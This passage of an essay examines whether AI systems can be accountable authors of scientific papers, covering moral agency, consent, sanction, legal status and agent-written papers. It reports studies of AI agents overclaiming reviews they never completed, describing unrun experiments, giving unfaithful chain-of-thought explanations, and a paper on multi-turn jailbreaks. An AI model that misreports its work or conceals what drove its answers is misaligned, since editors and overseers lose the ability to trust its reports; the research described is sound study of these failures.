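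Kukla (2012) had drawn attention to the same facts in *Author TBD*, which discusses ghostwriting, where a drug company, for example, pays a writer whose name does not appear on the paper. Kukla sees ghostwriting as a continuation of practices that researchers already accept, though most people treat it as a sharp break with the norms of authorship, and calls radically collaborative medical research "in an important sense unauthored". Levy takes up Kukla's observation that a ghostwriter is sometimes at least as able to answer for a paper as its official authors.

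But Kukla thinks this is a serious problem with no easy procedural solution, whereas Levy treats it as a reason to reconsider the rule. The fact that many people on a byline cannot answer for the paper doesn't settle the disagreement, because it might show only that journals are lax. Levy's case is stronger where nobody could comply with the rule. Kukla describes radically collaborative research as the gold standard in medicine, and a rule that leaves such research with no legitimate author is hard to defend.

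Levy concludes that either an author need not be accountable for the whole paper, or science has far fewer authors than anyone thinks. He sets out three ways to respond.

Journals could drop the accountability requirement altogether and give authorship to whoever makes a substantial intellectual contribution. Levy thinks many already do this in practice. He accepts that AI systems can then be authors, and that some already should be. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog makes much the same argument, but adds that for now it seems appropriate to require a paper to have some human authors as well. Somebody would then answer for each paper, without every author having to.

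Alternatively, journals could enforce the ICMJE's criteria as Levy reads them. This would exclude AI systems and a great many people who now count as authors. Those people could have a lesser status, which he calls "authorship-lite", while full authorship would go only to those who grasp the paper's overall contribution and enough of each component to vouch for it. Many radically collaborative papers would have no full authors. Levy does not find this absurd. Researchers might come to care less about authorship, and he wonders whether accountability rightly belongs to the scientific community as a whole.

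Levy's remaining option is to require local accountability, which means an author must make a significant intellectual contribution and be accountable only for that contribution. He calls this the least revisionary choice, since most people who are authors today would remain so. AI systems would stay excluded because, in his view, they cannot take responsibility even for their own part, now or in the foreseeable future. One of the three options in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* therefore does require responsibility of every author, despite the paper's title.

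Levy argues that because nobody understands the whole of a radically collaborative paper, nobody can be accountable for it. That follows if accountability means being able to explain and justify every part, but not if it means being bound to see that errors are corrected and to bear the consequences. The head of a large trial can undertake to do that for statistics she doesn't understand, much as a publisher can accept liability for a book in a language he can't read. It may be unwise of her to promise this, and unfair to punish her for a mistake she had no way of detecting, but she can do it even though no single person can explain the whole paper.

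### Accountability for one's own part

Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied to Levy in the same journal in July 2024. According to Segerdahl's summary on The Ethics Blog, they think Levy's local option is the correct interpretation of the ICMJE's fourth criterion. Nobody, sometimes not even the first author, can be responsible for an entire study. Researchers answer for the part they understand and are competent to judge. An AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility even for a part.

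Their version is more demanding than Levy's because it keeps the duty to act on suspicions about other parts of the study, both during the research and afterwards. Helgesson and Eriksson had earlier listed warning signs that should make a co-author speak up. A collaborator's results may look too good to be true, or a doctoral student may produce more than seems possible in the time. The report may omit, without comment, an outcome that the team originally considered one of the most important. Even a passing remark can be a warning sign. If the young researcher in the drug trial had joked over lunch about getting rid of awkward patients, the clinician would have had to ask what the researcher meant, even though the clinician couldn't have read the code herself.

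Helgesson and Eriksson also explain why authors should not have to check each other's work routinely. People collaborate because they lack one another's expertise, so they often could not do the checking. Even where they could, checking would take so much time that most collaborations would stop being worthwhile. Researchers have to trust their colleagues until they have a reason not to.

Local accountability works only if people can tell who did which part. When a figure turns out to be fabricated, each author may say that another one made it. Helgesson and Eriksson consider a rule under which everyone is responsible unless the evidence shows who was guilty. This would stop cheats from escaping by blaming each other and encourage researchers to document what they did, but it would punish innocent people who could not prove their innocence. They prefer that research groups state at the start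 what each member will do, record contributions as the work proceeds, and attach definite duties to each role.

Segerdahl raises a more radical doubt about AI systems, asking whether something that cannot take responsibility can make an intellectual contribution at all. Researchers are supposed to be able to judge whether an objection to their ideas is sound, and then either defend themselves or change their minds. He argues that when ChatGPT generates an objection, the researchers decide whether it is any good. In his view, ChatGPT is therefore a tool whose use they should describe, and it would be a misunderstanding to thank it as a colleague. If this were right, credit and accountability would not conflict, because an AI system would have earned no credit.

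Segerdahl's argument seems too quick, because someone can make a contribution without being able to evaluate it. Prony's hairdressers contributed to his tables, though they could not have assessed them. A student may hit on the crucial idea for a proof without being able to tell whether it works, and her supervisor would be wrong to leave her name off the paper just because he was the one who saw that it did. Segerdahl's test also concerns what a system can do, so a later system might pass it, whereas the editors intended to rule out AI authors on grounds that don't depend on how good the systems become.

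Resnik and colleagues reject the proposal to drop responsibility from the requirements for authorship. They agree that ethical standards should take account of new technology, but do not think AI agents justify this change, for the reasons already given about flawed data and public harm. This is an effective reply to anyone who wants a paper for which nobody is responsible. But they do not discuss the human authors who already fail to meet the requirement, on whom Levy bases his main argument.

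Their own position supports a modest version of the rule. They acknowledge that when an AI agent works autonomously, the researchers may not know every detail of what it did or decided, but they hold that a human should still take responsibility for the accuracy of its contributions. If a scientist can be accountable for an agent's work without knowing all the details, a lead investigator can be accountable for a statistician's. On this view, someone may have to answer for work they don't fully understand, but there is still no reason why every author should have to.

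A proposal from March 2026 divides the task in this way. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, whose contributors include Bibbins-Domingo of *JAMA* along with editors from *Nature* and the Public Library of Science, accepts that it is often unrealistic to hold every author accountable for all aspects of a paper. Everyone who deserves credit must remain accountable for their own contribution. At least some authors must also make sure that questions about any part of the work, including parts in which they were not involved, are investigated and resolved, with the outcome on record. (A later passage asks for at least one team member who is responsible for the "quality and integrity" of the paper, which sounds more like vouching, so the old ambiguity of the fourth criterion has not quite gone away.)

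The paper also gives a reason, which the other defences lack, to make every author accountable and not just one. It calls credit and accountability "inseparable" and explains familiar abuses as attempts to separate them. A senior professor who is listed as an author but did nothing gets credit for work he could not answer for. A ghostwriter shapes a paper without being named, so people who question it cannot reach her or see any financial interest she may have. If researchers could get the rewards of publication without the risks, they would have less reason to be careful about what they put their names to.

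"Inseparable" describes the relationship the paper hopes for between credit and accountability better than it describes current university guidelines. The paper reports a search of the websites of 146 leading American research universities, which found authorship guidelines at 145. Only 61 of those (42%) explicitly connected credit with accountability.

The argument from incentives also fits people better than software. A chatbot has no career to advance, so it cannot be tempted to exploit credit it hasn't earned. The company that sells it may have more to gain. A developer could advertise a long list of papers with its system's name on the byline while promising their readers nothing, which would put it in a similar position to a drug company that employs a ghostwriter. The paper adds little about AI, however. It reports that the journals in its survey that had an AI policy excluded AI authors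 for lack of accountability, and it describes this as the prevailing opinion.

### Five thousand physicists, the dead and a cat

Some bylines already include people who could not meet the accountability requirement. In May 2015, *Physical Review Letters* published a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors. The list came from the membership of ATLAS and CMS, two collaborations at the CERN laboratory. Habgood-Coote says that many of these people did not contribute to the research or the writing, or even read the paper.

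Asking each of the 5,154 authors to vouch for the whole paper would be pointless. If each spent one working day checking it, the checking would take more than 20 years of labour, at 250 working days a year. Even local accountability is hard to apply. Someone who built part of a detector could answer for that part, but CERN does not record who worked on which paper, so a reader could not match names to contributions. Habgood-Coote suggests holding the collaboration accountable as a body, which would give it a reason to maintain good internal review. He also compares membership to risk pooling, in which physicists put their labour into a common stock and each draws a share of the publications.

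A long author list does not by itself rule out accountability. Habgood-Coote also mentions a paper with 1,014 authors, hundreds of them undergraduates. If each student did a small, identifiable piece of the work, each could answer for that piece, and local accountability would suit them well. The physicists' list is different because it records membership of an organisation. Particle physics nevertheless produces measurements that other scientists trust, so a field can evidently function without an accountable individual behind each name. Those who think that every author must be accountable have to say either that the physicists are misusing the word "author" or that this requirement is a norm only in some fields. The second answer is more plausible, since the physicists know what their bylines mean.

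The Higgs paper listed a significant number of authors who had died before it came out. Much smaller papers also list dead authors, and few people object. Suppose a biologist designs an experiment, collects most of the data and dies before her colleagues write it up. She cannot approve the final version, explain her notes or correct a mistake. Her colleagues list her as an author anyway because she did much of the work.

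It matters when she died. If she had approved the manuscript and died the week after publication, she would have accepted accountability for the paper and then been unable to answer for it, but nobody would remove her name. So the premise can require at most that an author was once bound to answer, not that she remain available. But if she died before there was a manuscript, she never agreed to anything in it. A defender of the premise could say that she was accountable for her experiment while she was alive, as any researcher is. This favours the local form, because she could have answered for her own part but never for the paper.

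Someone might reply that the dead biologist is on the byline purely for credit while her colleagues answer for the paper, and that an AI system could have the same arrangement. The comparison is imperfect, because her colleagues may feel they owe it to her or her family to recognise what she did, and it is doubtful that anyone owes a computer program recognition. Still, her case shows that journals can tolerate an author who will never answer questions about a paper, as long as other authors will.

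In 1975 the physicist Jack Hetherington, of Michigan State University, published a paper on solid helium with his cat as co-author. He had written "we" throughout, and a colleague warned him that the journal would object to that in a single-author paper. Hetherington didn't want to retype the manuscript, so he added a second author, F. D. C. Willard. The "F. D." stood for *Felis domesticus* and the "C." for Chester, the cat's name. Willard was the name of Chester's father.

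We can explain what was wrong with that byline without the first premise. Chester had contributed nothing, so he would fail even the most generous test of authorship. The harm was slight, because Hetherington understood all of the work and could answer for it. In that respect the paper was better placed than a radically collaborative trial with a thousand human authors. But the byline did mislead readers, because F. D. C. Willard could not have answered a question about helium.

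A better test would be an animal that did contribute. Habgood-Coote mentions a paper by Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues that interviews several bonobos and lists them as authors, and he doesn't think it obvious that only human researchers can earn credit. The paper needed the bonobos' answers, but most psychological studies also need their human subjects, who rarely become authors. A bonobo also cannot correct the record if the researchers misreport its answers. People who see a byline as a record of credit may accept the bonobos as authors, while those who see it as a list of people to question will want to thank them in the acknowledgements instead.

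### The premise in its local form

Requiring every author to be accountable for the whole paper asks too much, and it isn't needed to ensure that somebody can answer for the work. It is easier to defend a rule that authors should be accountable for what they contributed and speak up if they have reason to doubt the rest, and that at least one of them should make sure questions about any part get answered. The people who did a piece of work can usually explain it best, so it makes sense for the same names to show who deserves the credit and whom to ask. Readers who see a name on a medical paper will generally assume that the person stands behind at least some of it.

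This is a case for a useful convention, and a convention can have exceptions, such as the dead biologist. The physicists have a convention of their own. Medical editors could also choose the Uehiro post's arrangement, in which an AI system appears on the byline and a human answers for its part. They would then have to tell readers that some named authors cannot answer for their work, and it is not clear what they would gain. A full description of the system's work in the methods section gives readers the same information without suggesting that they can write to the system as they would to an author. It does not give the system an author's credit, but whether that is a loss depends on whether a program can deserve any.

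With the local requirement in place, the argument against AI authors becomes:

1. An author must be accountable for their own contribution to the work.
2. An AI system cannot be accountable for any contribution.
3. Therefore, an AI system cannot be an author.

The conclusion still follows, but only with a stronger second premise. The original argument required only that an AI system could not be accountable for the work as a whole, which is true of many human authors too. The revised argument requires that it could not be accountable for even a single table. If AI systems are not the kind of thing that can be accountable, the size of the contribution makes no difference. But if a system only lacked an overview of the study or access to the patients' records, it would be in the same position as the clinician, who is an author.

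## Can an AI system be accountable?

Suppose an AI agent, not the young researcher, had written the line of code that dropped 40 patients from the drug trial. According to the local form of the argument, the agent could not be an author because it could not be accountable even for that line. In 2024 Resnik and Hosseini gave three reasons why AI systems cannot be accountable: they cannot explain intelligibly what they did, they cannot be morally responsible for it, and nobody can sanction them. By October 2026, when they and Robert Pennock wrote about AI agents, they accepted that some language models can give an account of their process, and rested their case mainly on moral responsibility. Other objections are that an AI system cannot consent to publication, that it may change with every update, and that the law does not treat it as a person.

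One of these grounds could fail even if others still hold. Some are also likely to hold longer than others, which matters to editors who want a rule that will last through the next few generations of AI agents.

### Moral agency

Resnik and colleagues adopt a view of moral agency that many philosophers hold, and they cite Immanuel Kant for it. On this view, a moral agent decides what to do from an understanding of its duty and is motivated from within to act on that decision. A program that blocks a submission until the number of patients in the table matches the number in the data does what an honest researcher would do, but it doesn't understand why the numbers should match or care whether they do. Resnik and colleagues think that current AI agents also lack this understanding and motivation, however well their behaviour fits moral principles. They see too little evidence that these systems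 have what both require, such as a body, consciousness, self-awareness, a personal history, and emotions like guilt and compassion.

Parts of this list are open to doubt. A researcher who has never felt guilt can still report his data accurately and correct his mistakes, and journals don't test authors for compassion. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial and that some philosophers propose less demanding criteria, citing two papers.

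The older of these is *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders. As Moruzzi summarises their view, an artificial system can be an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, which means roughly that it responds to its surroundings, can act without a prompt, and can change how it works in light of experience. An AI agent that runs an analysis, notices an error and revises its plan arguably meets this standard. Floridi and Sanders count such an agent as a moral one if its actions can do good or harm, and dropping the 40 patients could have done harm. But they deliberately separate moral agency from responsibility, so a system could pass their test and still not be something an editor can hold to account.

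Jen Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2024) argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. If Semler is right, the requirement that is hardest to test for no longer applies. Researchers would still need to find out whether a system grasps moral reasons and acts on them, but they could at least look for signs of that in its behavior.

Moruzzi reports that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever consider ChatGPT already a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, goals and plans. Even if they are right, this would not make it accountable, because a three-year-old also has beliefs and desires but is not accountable. Christian List, whom Moruzzi also discusses, thinks that nonhuman systems could in principle be morally responsible, but only if they had knowledge, control and a competence with norms that goes beyond having goals.

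The disagreement is partly about what the term is for. A low threshold is useful for deciding which systems can do harm and need watching. A higher threshold makes more sense for authorship, because an author must accept a duty to the journal and its readers. It need not be quite as high as the one Resnik and colleagues set, since it isn't obvious that understanding and acting on a duty to correct a paper requires a body or the capacity for guilt.

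Resnik and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI systems could become moral agents. They compare a present-day system to an eight-year-old, who will probably be an adult in ten years but should not vote in the meantime. This is a fair reply to anyone who would make AI systems authors because of what they may become. It is less helpful for deciding when a system has become a moral agent. A birth certificate shows when a child turns 18, but there is no agreed test for moral agency, and Resnik and colleagues think that progress towards one depends partly on understanding consciousness. A system might therefore meet their standard for years before anyone could tell.

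### Consent

The ICMJE's third criterion requires authors to approve the final version. This protects researchers from having their names put on conclusions they reject, and commits them to the paper. Resnik and colleagues hold that only an autonomous moral agent can validly consent, because consent is an informed choice based on one's own values and preferences.

In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, two researchers in Sweden put the question directly to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who worked at Sahlgrenska University Hospital, describes this in Scientific American's *We Asked GPT-3 to Write an Academic Paper about Itself*. She and her adviser, Steinn Steingrimsson, had GPT-3 write a paper about itself. They prompted it for each section, used its first, second or third attempt without editing the text, and finished the paper in two hours.

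The journal's submission form required a surname for the first author, GPT-3, so Thunström entered "None". She gave OpenAI's website as its affiliation and supplied her own and Steingrimsson's contact details. Then the form asked whether all the authors consented to publication. Thunström panicked briefly, typed a prompt asking GPT-3 whether it agreed to be first author together with her and Steingrimsson, and received the answer "Yes". She ticked the box with relief, and later wrote that her conscience would not have let her continue if the answer had been no. When the form asked about conflicts of interest, she put that question to GPT-3 as well, and the reply was that it had none. She and Steingrimsson laughed at themselves for treating the program as sentient when they knew it was not.

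The "Yes" is poor evidence of consent. GPT-3 produced likely continuations of a text, with some randomness in its choice of words, so it might have answered the same question differently on another try. It also kept no memory between sessions, so agreeing could not affect what it did later. ChatGPT declined the role of author a few months afterwards, most likely because OpenAI, which made both models, had trained it differently.

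The answer about conflicts of interest was wrong. The first author was GPT-3, an OpenAI product whose listed affiliation was OpenAI, and the paper was about GPT-3. The abstract of the preprint, *Can GPT-3 write an academic paper on itself, with minimal human input?*, concludes that the benefits of letting GPT-3 write about itself outweigh the risks. An OpenAI employee who wrote that sentence would have had to declare an interest.

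*Artificial Intelligence and Public Health* (2023) reports that its human authors sought GPT-3's consent as they would a junior researcher's, and that GPT-3 confirmed it fully understood and accepted responsibility for its work. The human authors then removed invalid quotes from GPT-3's text themselves.

A laboratory could set up one of today's agents to compare every number in a manuscript with the data and block the submission if anything fails to match. The agent's approval would be better informed than that of a co-author who only skims the draft. This check would be valuable, but it would not commit the agent to anything. A human author who approves a paper and then ignores a letter about an error in it has broken her word. Moruzzi explains that van Woudenberg and his co-authors deny that ChatGPT can promise or assert anything in this sense, because it cannot bear the obligations that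 follow.

If they are right, consent adds little to the argument from moral agency, because whether a system can approve a paper or only check it depends on whether it can take on obligations. Approval also protects the author's name, but that matters only if the author cares what appears under it.

### Giving an account

If a graduate student leaves some data out of a report, the head of the laboratory expects her to explain why. Resnik and Hosseini use this example to show what accountability requires, and in 2024 they held that AI systems could not meet that requirement. A year earlier, both had signed the statement by Kaebnick and colleagues, which said that AI might be able to explain how an article was produced. The earlier view has held up better. An agent asked why it dropped 40 patients will now give a clear and sensible explanation, but it may not describe how the line that excluded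 them got into the code.

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this by giving 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints of six kinds. When a hint changed the answer, a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. The least faithful model did so in 39.7% of these cases and the most faithful in 89.9%. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. An editor who receives only the final answer would often miss what influenced it, even when the model had acknowledged that influence in its reasoning.

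Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem with ordinary questions. Models showed systematic biases that they never mentioned, and they justified their answers in other ways. Models trained to reason at length did better but still had the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs the steps to reach the answer, but that at other times a model keeps producing reasoning after it has settled on its answer.

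The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will conclude about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

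(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, including stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

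However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men, so the principle evidently had not determined its choice.

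Other research is mixed on whether models have special access to their own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models could estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no more accurately than other models' temperatures. It concludes that such access is possible on some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that in one common kind of test, models could produce their reports about themselves from the input alone, without consulting any internal state.

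An editor will often ask simply what the agent did. Agents can misreport this even though the record of their actions is in front of them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files and report how they had done it, then compared the reports with logs of what each agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent saw none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

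Research papers by AI agents have similar faults. *Into the Unknown* (2026) found false claims of completed work in 68 of 135 agent-written papers. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), the developers of another system report that their writing agent described experiments nobody had run, although they had told it not to. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cautions that most evidence on the honesty of agents' papers depends on the opinion of experts or of a single AI judge. This criticism applies less to Smyth and colleagues, who also used an AI judge to classify the reports but could check in the logs which files an agent had opened.

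One reply is that people can't reliably report their own reasoning either. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that were shown not to have caused them. Journals don't demand accurate introspection from human authors, so it would be unfair to demand it from an AI system.

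This reply works for part of the editor's question. Suppose the agent explains that patients who skip their tablets reveal little about what the drug does. The statistician can judge whether that is a good reason for leaving them out, wherever it came from. But the editor may also want to know whether the agent added the line after seeing that the result was weaker without it. When investigators ask this about a person, they can read her emails and question her colleagues, and she knows she may lose her job if they catch her lying. With an agent, they would have to rely on the logs, though for some purposes good logs would be better than a human memory.

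Resnik and Hosseini insist that the system itself should provide the explanation. If the aim is to find out what happened, it is hard to see why. The statistician traced the fault in the original trial by reading somebody else's code. If the aim is to hold the system to account, it does matter who gives the explanation, but then the objection is again about moral responsibility. They point out themselves that a system could explain its work intelligibly and still not be morally responsible for it.

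### Sanction

A university can punish a researcher for misconduct. Resnik and Hosseini argue that nothing comparable could happen to an AI system. It doesn't have interests, values, feelings or a reputation in the way that people do, and law enforcement cannot punish it.

After an AI system makes an error, a journal could refuse papers that used that system, and the developer could retrain or delete the model. Retraining might prevent a repeat more reliably than reprimanding a person does. But preventing a repeat doesn't make retraining a punishment, just as replacing a faulty fuel pump prevents another failure without punishing anything.

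Penalties are also meant to make people careful in advance. Moruzzi notes that AI does not respond to incentives, so offering a system copyright will not encourage it to create more. This needs some qualification, because developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that such training can make models more sensitive to what graders seem to reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty. A developer who penalised every false claim of completed work might well end up with a more honest agent.

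That is a kind of incentive, but the developer controls it and normally applies it before the paper exists. The editor with a complaint about the drug trial cannot use it. Giving the agent something to lose would not help either. Suppose a university opened a bank account in the agent's name and deducted money for each retraction. The deductions would worry only the owner of the account, unless the agent's designers had built it to pursue money. A public record of the agent's errors would likewise hurt the company that sells it.

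Some human authors also have little to lose. A retired 85-year-old professor with no grants can publish a paper without any editor asking how the journal would punish her. Still, a retraction would probably embarrass her, and her old colleagues might reproach her. Shoemaker would count that reproach as a sanction. Reproaching an AI system makes sense only if the system can care about being reproached, which again depends on the dispute about consciousness and motivation.

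### Which system would answer?

Two years passed before a reader questioned the drug trial, and in that time a developer may replace the model behind an agent several times. Resnik and colleagues point out that AI agents keep changing through updates, learning and fine-tuning (further training on new examples), and they leave open how to tell whether an agent is still the same one. They raise this as a problem for quality control, while Moruzzi raises it for copyright, where the law would need a way to decide which system was the author as versions and uses change.

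An AI system's name on a byline would be just as unclear. It could refer to the model, which runs in many conversations at once and has no record of the trial in most of them. It could also refer to the run that did the analysis, but that run ended when the job did. A product name such as ChatGPT might last longer, but the product could contain a different model by the time anyone asked. OpenAI has since retired GPT-3, so anyone who questions the 2022 paper today will have to contact the two humans whose details Thunström put on the form.

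The problem is worse when several agents share the work. Agents often start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of a job. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so in 44 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 61. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's warning that another of its models, Opus 5, "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Suppose a subagent dropped the 40 patients and the main agent, unaware of this, wrote that the analysis included everyone. If both ran on the same model, they would differ only in their instructions and in what they had seen. Retraining that model would affect both agents and every other copy, almost all of which had nothing to do with the trial.

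People also change over time, and they forget. A university may replace its entire staff over 50 years and still have to honour an old contract, because the law treats it as the same university. Journals could adopt a similar convention by requiring someone to keep a frozen copy of the model with the study's logs, and treating that copy as the named system. This would help investigators, because they could run the copy again, which they cannot do with a person. But a restored copy reading the logs would be much like the statistician reading his colleague's code. A convention could settle which system has to reply, but whether one copy can deserve blame for what another did is a harder question. Philosophers have not settled the human version of it.

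### Legal status

COPE described AI tools as "non-legal entities" in 2023, and courts have since considered whether such a tool can legally be an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in an image, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming an AI system he called the Creativity Machine as its sole author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused because a human being must be the original author of a work. In 2025, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. As Moruzzi recounts, copyright law mentions machines only as instruments for reproducing or perceiving works and never as holders of rights.

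The ruling concerns who owns a text, not who answers for it, so it does not decide who can be the author of a scientific paper. Scientists employed by the US government generally have no US copyright in the papers they write as part of their job, but they are still the authors. The case does raise the question of whether being human matters in itself, which also applies to the journals' ban.

Moruzzi thinks the human-authorship rule stands in for a set of capacities. An author has intentions that explain why the work is the kind of work it is, controls how it takes shape, and expresses a point of view that they can defend or revise when others challenge it. A minimum driving age similarly stands in for judgement that most children lack. In *Naruto v. Slater*, a case about a macaque that set off a photographer's camera, Moruzzi reaches the same result whether she asks about capacities or species,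 because the macaque did not set out to take a photograph and did not control the process.

To test current AI, she imagines a robot that covers a gallery wall in wet clay, as Andy Goldsworthy did, and manages the temperature and humidity to produce a particular pattern of cracks. It might control the conditions more finely than he could. Moruzzi replies that the people who calibrate and supervise the robot set the limits of its control. This reply is convincing for the robot but less so for an agent that picks its own hypothesis and methods, since doctoral students also work within limits that a supervisor sets.

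If Moruzzi is right, the rule would lose its justification for any system that had the required capacities, and it is not a prejudice against nonhumans. She accepts this and argues only that nobody has shown that current systems have those capacities. Most journals' rules would also lose their justification for such a system, because they exclude AI systems for lacking a capacity. Editors who would refuse even such a system would need a different reason, such as Kaebnick and colleagues' wish to foster a community of persons.

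The law already treats some non-human entities as persons. A corporation, for example, can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. Resnik and colleagues consider the objection that AI agents may soon gain a similar status. They think the barriers to legal recognition may be lower than the barriers to moral agency, since changing the law requires only a change in attitudes and customs. They also expect companies that sell or use AI agents to want to shift liability onto the agents. They reply that the law cannot settle an ethical question, since apartheid was also legal. They add that the law gives even corporations only some of the rights of people. Corporations can own patents but cannot be inventors, and they can be authors under copyright law only through the work of people they hire.

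The comparison with corporations shows that something can be accountable without having a mind of its own. A drug company can receive a complaint, investigate it, withdraw a claim and compensate patients. But it does this through people. Its employees read the letters and check the data, and its directors worry about fines. A company without staff or assets could do none of this. An AI system with legal personality and nothing else would be in much the same position, and a developer could use it to avoid paying compensation. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the system to have funds, insurance and a human representative. The system would then be liable in a meaningful sense, but the representative would answer the editor's letters.

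The United Kingdom has a simpler solution for copyright in computer-generated works. It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as the author, so somebody can be held responsible without making the computer a legal person.

### Which grounds could give way

Better technology could remove the objection that AI systems cannot explain their work. Their explanations are already fluent and may become accurate. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether models can learn to describe their internal processes, and not just their likely outputs. Complete logs would help even if models cannot learn to do this. An editor who excludes AI systems from authorship only because they cannot explain themselves should expect to revise the rule.

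New laws or institutions could remove other obstacles to accountability. A legislature could make an AI system liable and require someone to fund it, and journals could decide which version of a system a name refers to. These changes would not require any advance in AI, but people would still have to keep the old version running and pay the damages.

Moral agency is different because people disagree about what it requires, as well as about what AI systems can do. If it requires consciousness, better test scores will not show that a system is a moral agent. If Semler is right that it does not require consciousness, a system might qualify sooner than most editors expect. The answer also affects whether a system can consent, if consenting means taking on an obligation, and whether it can be punished, if punishment means doing something the system would mind.

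The second premise is true of AI agents under present arrangements, but nobody has shown that it must be true of every future system. The *Nature* journals' statement that language models do not "currently" qualify is more accurate than an unqualified ban. For now, an editor asking about the 40 missing patients can get a useful explanation from the agent and better evidence from its logs, but still needs a person or an organisation to take responsibility for the correction.

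## What happened when AI agents produced research papers

Since early 2025, researchers and AI companies have released several papers in which AI agents did most of the work. For each one, someone had to decide whom to list as authors, and readers needed a person to contact with questions. Most journals and conferences refuse to list an AI system as an author, so agents' work has usually appeared under human names.

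### Agents' work under human names

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, worked with academics to build The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas for machine-learning research, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the results and writes a manuscript. In 2025 its developers sent three of its manuscripts to the workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted one of them, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)*.

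The developers had given the system a broad topic and picked the three manuscripts, but they did not edit the text. The reviewers knew that a few submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave the successful paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The developers had agreed with the organisers to withdraw any accepted paper, and they withdrew this one before publication, so nobody had to answer for it in the scientific literature.

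Sakana AI describes it as the first fully AI-generated paper to pass "a rigorous human peer-review process". That description is generous, because workshops are much easier to get into than the main conference, and none of the three manuscripts met the main conference's standard.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described the system in *Nature* that March. All eight authors are human, and three are listed as contacts for readers. This is normal for a paper about a machine, since its builders can defend what they say about it, though they are less able to defend every experiment it runs. Lu and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract that such systems could overload peer review and add noise to the literature. They also found that the system writes better papers when it runs on a more capable model, so later versions may get past reviewers more often.

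Zochi, a system from the company Intology, produced *Tempest*, a paper that the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted for its main conference in 2025. The paper presents a way to get chatbots to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. Its named authors are two people, Andy Zhou and Ron Arel. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) explains that human experts must verify Zochi's output before the experiments begin, before the writing begins, and again when the paper is finished. Someone who has made those checks knows at least something about how the result was produced.

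Luo and colleagues also warn that these acceptances give unscrupulous researchers a reason to flood conferences with agents' papers under their own names, to pad their CVs. A ban on AI authors does nothing to stop them, because their papers list only humans as authors.

Other researchers treat the agent openly as a tool. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that automated parts of a project on training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual method. Its developers verified the results, edited the manuscript and submitted it to the artificial life conference ALIFE 2026, which accepted it as a main conference talk. The developers state that the human authors remain responsible for the paper's methods and claims.

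Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, had less help. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia generated a paper in arithmetic geometry "without any human intervention", yet cites that paper as "Feng26", after a human mathematician. Readers therefore have someone to contact, but the name alone would mislead them about who did the mathematics.

### A conference that required AI authors

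On 22 October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference that reversed the usual rule on authorship. Every paper had to have an AI system as first author, and humans could only be co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that bans on AI authors make agents' work hard to study, because researchers often hide how they use AI. The organisers therefore made every team fill in a checklist of what the AI system had done.

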